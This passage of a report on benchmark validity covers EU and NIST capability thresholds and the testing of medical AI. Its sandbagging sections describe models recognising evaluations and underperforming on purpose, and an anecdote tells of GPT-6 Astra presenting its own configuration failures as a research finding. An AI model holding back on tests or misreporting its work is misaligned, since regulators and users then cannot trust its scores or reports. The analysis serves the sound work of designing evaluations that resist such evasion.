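They also tested whether the ranking depended on any one benchmark. Removing each benchmark in turn changed the order of between 3% and 5% of model pairs. They consider the ranking robust enough for practical purposes, but a regulator would also need to know how many models crossed the threshold, which this percentage doesn't show.

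They recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. The regulator should then run some of the same models on both the old and new benchmarks. Otherwise, a model could change category just because the tests changed.

### Benchmarks or training computation

If the general factor mostly tracks model size, as Kearns argues, a benchmark threshold adds little to a training computation threshold. Both would cover roughly the same models, and training computation is easier to check. Developers can estimate it before training ends, and they can't lower it by making a model answer badly.

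The main reply is that smaller models can be more efficient. Meta reports using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, which is well above the legal threshold. Qwen2.5-72B has less than a fifth as many parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, its training took about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold.

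| Model | Training computation | Computation threshold | Benchmark score | Illustrative benchmark threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Above | 0.523 | Below |
| Qwen2.5-72B | About 8 × 10²⁴ | Below | 1.108 | Above |

The two thresholds therefore classify these models in opposite ways. But Qwen's result is uncertain because GPQA-diamond has only 198 questions, which gives a score near 45% a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points for a single run. With the weight of 3.27, that error becomes about 0.12 on the combined score, which is as large as Qwen's margin above the threshold.

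A computation threshold can also cover too many models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that the systemic-risk rules would apply to about 5 to 15 developers. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and they want the Commission to explore thresholds that consider capability.

A regulator could use training computation as an early warning and benchmarks to find efficient models that computation alone would miss. To justify the extra testing, the regulator should check whether benchmark scores predict performance on riskier tasks among models trained with similar amounts of computation. If they don't, a benchmark threshold adds little to what the regulator already knows from computation.

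### What the Code of Practice asks of evaluations

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code covers models with systemic risk. Developers who sign it agree to evaluate four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
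- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

For each of these, they must define measurable tiers based on capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must also leave a safety margin for problems such as tests that underestimate the model's capabilities.

Full evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the results are accurate in the test setting, and the Code's examples of it include large enough samples and control of confounding variables. External validity means the results are a reasonable guide to behaviour elsewhere. Construct validity is not required. An evaluation labelled as a test of cyber capability could therefore be accurate and reproducible, yet measure general capability instead.

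The Code comes closest to a discriminant requirement in its rules for "similarly safe or safer" models, which face lighter obligations. To qualify as one with respect to a given risk, a model must score no higher than an accepted reference model on both general capability benchmarks and benchmarks specific to that risk, apart from negligible or harmless differences. Comparing scores on the risk-specific benchmarks is useful only if they measure something that the general ones miss.

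### Separate thresholds for cyber and biological capability

To justify a separate cyber threshold, an evaluator needs evidence that cyber scores provide more information than a general index. Two cyber benchmarks in different formats should correlate more strongly with each other than with a general index that contains no cyber tests. They should also predict success at a realistic task, such as breaking into a simulated network, better than the general index does.

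The correlation between cyber scores and general capability scores determines how much a regulator could miss by relying on the general index. Suppose both scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the cyber threshold is 1, and a model has an average general score.

| Correlation between general and cyber scores | Spread of cyber scores at a given general score | Chance that the model exceeds the cyber threshold |
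|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.31 | Less than 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 11% |

If general and cyber scores have a correlation of 0.95, a cyber test would rarely change the regulatory decision for a model with an ordinary general score. With a correlation of 0.60, about one such model in nine would be over the cyber threshold. These estimates assume normally distributed scores without measurement error. Among models with the same general score, standardized cyber scores have a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation.

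Even with a correlation of 0.95, a regulator may reasonably keep a separate cyber test, because a developer could train a future model heavily on cyberattacks and little else.

Biological capability needs its own tests for the same reason. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that adding coding benchmarks would not help assess it. But a biological benchmark can also fail to isolate that capability, as WMDP did when refusals counted as wrong answers. Evaluators should therefore test a version of the model with as few safety restrictions as possible, and measure separately how well the restrictions work.

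### Guidance from NIST and its partners

US guidance on benchmark evaluation is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results. NIST also took comments until 6 October on AI 200-2, a draft framework for designing evaluations.

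*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on AI 800-2, and in July it still linked to the draft version. The network's members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. Under the guidance, evaluators should define the construct precisely in advance and record whether each benchmark measures it directly or is only related to it. They should also compare the benchmark with existing tests of similar abilities and keep different components of an ability from distorting one another.

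These are useful first steps towards checking convergent and discriminant validity, but the guidance omits correlations across models and the interpretation of results. An evaluator could follow all of it and still not know whether a cyber score measures something different from a general capability score.

### A score just below the threshold

Suppose a law sets a threshold of 150 on an index like Epoch AI's, and a model has an estimated score of 149 with a standard error of 2. If the errors are normally distributed and the regulator has no other information, the chance that the model's true score exceeds 150 is about 31%.

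More testing can reduce this uncertainty. If four times as many independent questions halved the standard error and the estimate stayed at 149, the chance would fall to 16%.

The estimated chance that a model's true score exceeds 150 also depends on other information about the model. Suppose models trained with similar computation have true scores that average 145, with a standard deviation of 4. Combining this with the test result gives an estimate of 148.2 with a standard error of 1.8, so the chance of exceeding 150 is again about 16%. If similar models averaged 155 instead, the chance would be about 54%. The regulator should decide in advance whether to use such information, because it could change the decision for the same test result.

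The standard error also depends on whether the law concerns accuracy on a benchmark's own questions or accuracy on all similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes between the two. The second is harder to estimate because the benchmark contains only a sample of those questions. In NIST's data, some pairs of models differed significantly in the first kind of accuracy but not in the second. A law about capability needs the second kind, because it concerns how models perform beyond the benchmark's own questions.

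Even that standard error doesn't account for the choice of benchmarks. If the benchmarks correlate weakly, replacing one of them could move the index by several points. A regulator can estimate this effect by leaving out each benchmark in turn and recalculating the scores of models near the threshold.

### Who bears the mistakes

If the regulator wrongly includes a model, its developer pays for extra testing, security and paperwork, and customers may have to wait for the release. Small developers have less money to cover these costs. The regulator also loses time it could spend on riskier models. The EU unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

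If the regulator wrongly exempts a model from the extra rules, its developer saves money, but other people may be harmed by an attack or accident that the rules might have prevented. Most of those people had no say in the decision.

A regulator can set the cut-off by weighing the two mistakes against each other. If missing a dangerous model is four times as bad as wrongly including a safe one, the regulator should include any model with more than a 1 / (1 + 4) = 20% chance of exceeding the threshold. This rule includes the model with an estimate of 149, which has a 31% chance. With a standard error of 2, the rule is the same as lowering the cut-off to 148.3. If both mistakes were equally bad, the cut-off would stay at 150 and the regulator would leave the model out.

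The ratio of four is invented, and people will disagree about the real one. But a regulator that only compares the estimate with 150 is treating the two mistakes as equally serious, perhaps without meaning to.

The AI Act divides the burden of proof according to training computation. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is highly capable. The developer can submit reasons why the model still poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether they are sufficient (EY, 2025). Below that level, the presumption doesn't apply, so the Commission may have to establish a model's capability itself. When the evidence is unclear, a small, efficient model is therefore more likely to avoid being classified as posing systemic risk than a large one with the same abilities.

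### Training towards the tests

Developers usually want high benchmark scores, and some train their models on material that closely resembles the tests. A legal threshold gives developers near it a reason to want low scores instead. Deliberately underperforming on a test is called *sandbagging*.

Qwen2.5-72B would have fallen below the illustrative threshold if it had answered just eight more of the 198 GPQA-diamond questions incorrectly. Hobbhahn and colleagues also suggest a cheaper procedure in which a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further testing. But a developer could then avoid the remaining tests by lowering only the MMLU-Pro score.

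Correlations between benchmark scores offer little protection against deliberate underperformance. If every model lost five percentage points on every benchmark, the correlations would not change. If one model in 50 underperformed on every benchmark, they would hardly change, and its consistently low scores would look like ordinary weakness. Underperformance on a single benchmark is easier to notice because that score would be lower than the model's other scores would suggest, but a real weakness in that subject would look the same.

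Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage sandbagging, since customers also see the low scores. Reputation is a weaker deterrent if a developer can give the regulator one version of a model and advertise another. They recommend banning training on the test questions, and using the regulator's own result if the regulator gets a substantially higher score with the methods the developer claims to have used.

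Keeping questions secret makes it harder to train a model to score higher or lower on a test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST launched a programme in 2026 that hides test data from models before testing, beginning with models that handle images as well as text. But developers can't check their own models against secret questions, which is why Hobbhahn and colleagues prefer public benchmarks where the law relies on self-assessment. A regulator could use public tests for a first check and secret ones for models near the threshold.

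### Models that recognise tests

A model might also underperform without its developer intending it. The Code's definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and doing worse on purpose, and developers who sign the Code must use the best available methods to reduce this risk.

Models often suspect that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Alignment evaluations examine how a model chooses to behave, so this result doesn't show that the model did worse on capability tests. Most models could recognise a list of multiple-choice science questions as a test, which is harmless if they still try to answer correctly.

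But if a model held back whenever it recognised a test, adding more tests of the same kind would not reveal it. All its scores would be too low, and they could still show excellent convergent validity.

Evaluators need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. They can briefly train a copy of the model on tasks like those in the benchmark, then test it on new ones. If its score rises much more than those of comparable models given the same training, the model may have been holding back, or it may just learn faster. Evaluators can also compare test results with what the model does in ordinary use after release. A model that scores poorly on cyber tests but regularly finds serious software flaws for its users needs retesting, even if its benchmark scores agree closely with one another.

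## Using capability scores in high-stakes deployment decisions

A regulator may need to know how capable a model is in general, but a company, hospital or public agency has to decide whether it is good enough for a particular job. If a benchmark suite has passed the checks for the single-capability claim, a buyer can use its scores to draw up a shortlist, because a model that scores much higher is probably better at most jobs that depend on that capability. How well the model does a particular job also depends on who uses it, what information they give it and how serious each kind of mistake is.

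| Who is deciding | What validated scores support | What still needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| A company buying an office assistant | A shortlist of generally strong models | Success on its own files, with its own staff |
| A hospital | A judgment that a model probably has the necessary knowledge | Whether doctors or patients make better decisions with it, and how often it makes dangerous errors |
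| An agency that processes benefit claims | A judgment that a model reads and reasons well about documents | Error rates for different groups of claimants, and whether staff catch the errors |

### How much an index leaves open

An *outside criterion* is a measure of success that doesn't come from the benchmark suite, such as the share of a company's invoices that a model processes correctly. If a general index correlates at 0.70 with this criterion across models, it accounts for 0.70², or 49%, of the variance in the criterion.

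If the index explains 49% of the variance in job success, then among models with the same index score, job success still has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.49) = 0.71 times the overall standard deviation. The difference between two such models has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.71 = 1.01 times the overall one, so models that tie on the index typically differ by about one overall standard deviation on the job. If success rates vary between models with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, that is a difference of about 12 points.

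Some of this difference may be noise in the job results. If the reliability of those results is 0.70, correcting for the noise raises the correlation from 0.70 to 0.70 / √0.70 = 0.84. Models with tied scores would then typically differ by about 0.8 standard deviations in true job success.

The index is still useful for excluding weak models. If scores are normally distributed, the model with the higher index score is better at the job in about 75% of randomly chosen pairs. But when two models are only a tenth of a standard deviation apart on the index, the higher-scoring one is better only 53% of the time. Among five models with the same index score, the best at the job will on average be about 0.8 standard deviations above the group's mean, so a trial that can identify it is valuable.

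The correlation itself should come from models like those on the shortlist, because mixing old and new models usually inflates it.

### Two models that tie on Epoch's index

Epoch AI also tests models on its own work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results against the standards it applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

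Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of Epoch's capabilities index in November. But when Hong (2026) graded their work by hand in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

A 17-point gap between two models with the same index score is unsurprising if the index correlates at about 0.70 with this kind of work, but one pair of models isn't enough to estimate that correlation. The gap is also uncertain. If the difference between the models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, an 11-task test would give a 95% interval of about 0 to 34 points.

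The decision also depends on the criterion. Neither model met Epoch's full standard on any task, so a manager who wants to hand over whole tasks would reject both. A manager who wants first drafts for staff to correct might reasonably prefer Claude Fable 5.2.

Models may meet the easier requirements first, so an average score of 65% may leave more than a third of the work to be done. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An employee would have to find that mistake before using any of the results.

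The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* counts an AI's work on a real freelance project as a success only if human judges find it at least as good as a paid professional's. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Because the criterion is all-or-nothing, these rates are a better guide to whether AI can replace a contractor than to whether it can help one.

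Tests of professional work can also disagree about which model is best. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a set of 206 tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design, although it did badly at software engineering. Job performance is not a single attribute, and benchmark performance need not be one either, so a buyer needs a criterion close to its own work.

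### Medical exams and hospital cases

*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) examined the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years and found that 60% of the studies used public benchmarks based on medical exams. Examiners have refined these exams over decades by observing people, and Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the exams also measure language models' readiness for practice.

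They tested this for MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. For each question, they found 10 doctors' notes from a large academic hospital in which the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, appeared in the assessment and plan. They then compared models' accuracy on the exam questions and on the matched hospital cases.

| Model | MedQA | Hospital cases | Hospital cases matched to questions it got right |
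|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

Alaa and colleagues describe a modest correlation between the two kinds of accuracy, but the published figures give −0.06 across seven models. The 95% interval runs from −0.78 to 0.73, which includes the 0.70 in the earlier example. Without GPT-4, which often gave no answer on the hospital notes, the correlation is 0.18. Seven models are too few to show whether MedQA ranks models well for hospital work.

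The last column, which shows accuracy on hospital cases matched to exam questions the model got right, contains better evidence. Alaa and colleagues find that this accuracy is only slightly higher than overall accuracy on hospital cases, and conclude that a correct exam answer doesn't strongly predict success in practice. But overall accuracy already includes the cases in the last column, so a fairer comparison is with cases matched to questions the model got wrong.

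Because every question had the same number of cases, we can calculate a model's accuracy on cases matched to questions it got wrong. For Llama 3, 0.48 = 0.54 × 0.56 + 0.46 × x, so this accuracy, x, is about 0.39. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy was 45% on cases matched to questions they got right and about 23% on cases matched to questions they got wrong. MedQA results therefore help predict which hospital cases a model will handle correctly, although some of the pattern could arise because certain conditions are easy to recognize in both settings.

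For a hospital, the low level of accuracy matters more than either comparison. On average, models failed more than half of the cases matched to exam questions they had answered correctly. Hospital notes don't offer answer options, and they include irrelevant detail that exam questions mostly leave out. MedQA also focuses more on diagnosis and less on treatment than hospital work does. Some of the failures may come from the matching, since two patients with the same diagnosis can present very differently. The models are also old, so their accuracy is a poor guide to how current models would perform.

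Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals test public benchmarks against their own records and publish the results without sharing patient data. A hospital that can do this could also test the models directly on its records, which would better inform its own decision. The published results would mainly help hospitals and researchers who can't run such a test.

### Simulated patients and real ones

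In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, rather than just answering exam questions. The system uses one language model to play five doctors with different roles, such as proposing diagnoses, choosing tests and looking for evidence against the leading diagnosis.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
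|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

These figures come from Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The physicians in the first row could consult reference materials. The Chinese news outlet 字母榜, in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), gives the number of hard cases as 304 and describes one in which a patient had weak legs, bruises and bleeding gums. GPT-5 working alone pursued a nerve disorder, while MAI-DxO connected the symptoms with earlier stomach surgery and a diet low in fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

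The study measured whether the system reached the known diagnosis and estimated the cost of the tests ordered. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study did not establish what would happen to patients. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that the comparison left out the specialists who would normally treat such difficult cases. The study provides strong evidence of diagnostic ability when the necessary information is available on request. Microsoft plans a study with a US medical centre in which real patients will use the system.

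An earlier study in *Science* came closer to practice because it used real patient records, which include the clutter that exam questions leave out. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave an OpenAI reasoning model emergency cases at three stages, from triage to admission. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors. But the hospital had already treated these patients, so the model's advice could not affect their care.

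Neither study involved patients describing their own symptoms to a model. Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues tested this in a 2025 experiment, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (a version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026). They gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios drawn from a set of ten. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked.

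| Who worked through the scenarios | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group on either measure. They often left out relevant symptoms, and they didn't always include the right condition in their answer even when it appeared in the model's output. A score for the model alone therefore greatly overstated what the person and the model could do together.

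Bean, Payne and colleagues also found that neither medical benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted these failures, so MAI-DxO's accuracy in simulation may not carry over to conversations with patients. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but only a test with real users can show whether that helps people make better decisions.

### Why a high average allows rare severe errors

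Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of a model's errors are dangerous. Suppose model A is 95% accurate and 2% of its errors are dangerous, while model B is 90% accurate and 0.1% of its errors are dangerous. In 100,000 cases, A makes 5,000 errors, of which 100 are dangerous, and B makes 10,000 errors, of which 10 are dangerous. A hospital might reasonably choose B despite its lower accuracy.

Small tests can easily miss errors this rare. If a model makes no dangerous errors in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n. A model with no dangerous errors in 304 cases could still have a rate of about 1%, or about 1,000 dangerous errors in 100,000 cases. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 cases without a dangerous error.

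Testing a model on many examples of a known danger takes fewer cases than testing it on a random sample. Suppose 0.5% of the messages patients send to a hospital describe an emergency. A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain only about five emergencies. If the hospital instead collects 300 emergency messages and the model recognizes them all, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 1%. Since emergencies are 0.5% of messages, this corresponds to at most about 5 missed emergencies per 100,000 messages. A random sample would need about 60,000 messages to establish the same limit. However, the targeted test covers only dangers that someone thought to include.

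Using a second model as a check helps less if both models make the same mistakes. Two models that each miss 1% of emergencies will both miss only 0.01% if their errors are independent. If the second model also misses half of the emergencies the first one misses, both miss 0.5%, which is 50 times as many.

### A sequence for the decision

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI assistant that reads patients' messages about their symptoms and advises them how urgently to seek care. The hospital should first write down the task and the possible harms. Success means that patients go to the right place at the right time, not just that the assistant names the right condition. The worst error is telling someone with an emergency to stay at home. Sending too many people to the emergency department also does harm because it makes patients there wait longer. The hospital should decide how many errors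 of each kind it would accept and compare those numbers with how many its staff make now.

Next, the hospital should find benchmarks for the skills the assistant needs, such as medical knowledge, judging urgency and asking for missing information. For each skill, it should look for at least two benchmarks in different formats whose scores agree among recent models. A benchmark's name isn't enough to establish what it measures, since some bias benchmarks behave like reasoning tests. If no benchmark covers a skill, such as getting relevant details from a worried patient, the hospital has to test that skill in the trial.

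The hospital should then ask whether these benchmarks add anything to a general index. Zhu found that several factors predicted economic benchmarks slightly better than an average did, so one number can leave out useful information. If the index correlates at r₁ with success at the job, the medical benchmark at r₂, and the two with each other at r₁₂, together they explain this share of the variance in job success:

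(r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Suppose a general capability index has a correlation of 0.70 with performance on medical work and 0.85 with a medical benchmark. If the benchmark's own correlation with performance is 0.75, the two scores together explain 58% of the variance in performance, compared with 49% for the index alone. If it is 0.60, they still explain only 49%. A medical benchmark can therefore correlate quite well with medical work and add almost nothing to what a general index already predicts. One hospital will seldom have job results for enough models to estimate these correlations, so it would need to pool data with others.

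After choosing a shortlist, the hospital can run the assistants on incoming messages without showing patients the replies. Clinicians can compare the replies with their own advice and check how the assistants handle the targeted set of emergencies. If an assistant passes, the hospital can randomly assign patients to it or to the usual service, with clinicians checking every reply before it goes out. This trial should measure what patients do. It would need about 390 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 44% to 54%. A trial of that size would still be far too small to measure rare severe errors.

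Researchers can also compare two models by randomly assigning people to use one or the other. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people used either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures the benefit to users directly, although one task can't show how large the benefit would be in other work.

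If the trial succeeds, the hospital should expand the service gradually and set a rule for pausing it. If it accepts one severe error per 10,000 messages, it would expect two in the first 20,000. At that rate or lower, the chance of six or more is less than 2%, so six would be a reasonable point to pause the service and investigate. The hospital should still examine each severe error as soon as it finds it.

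This rule works only if the hospital finds the errors. Some patients who get bad advice will go to another hospital or never complain, so staff should contact a random sample of the patients the assistant told to stay home. The hospital should also repeat the targeted tests whenever the supplier changes the model, its instructions or the software around it, because the trial results apply only to the version those patients used.
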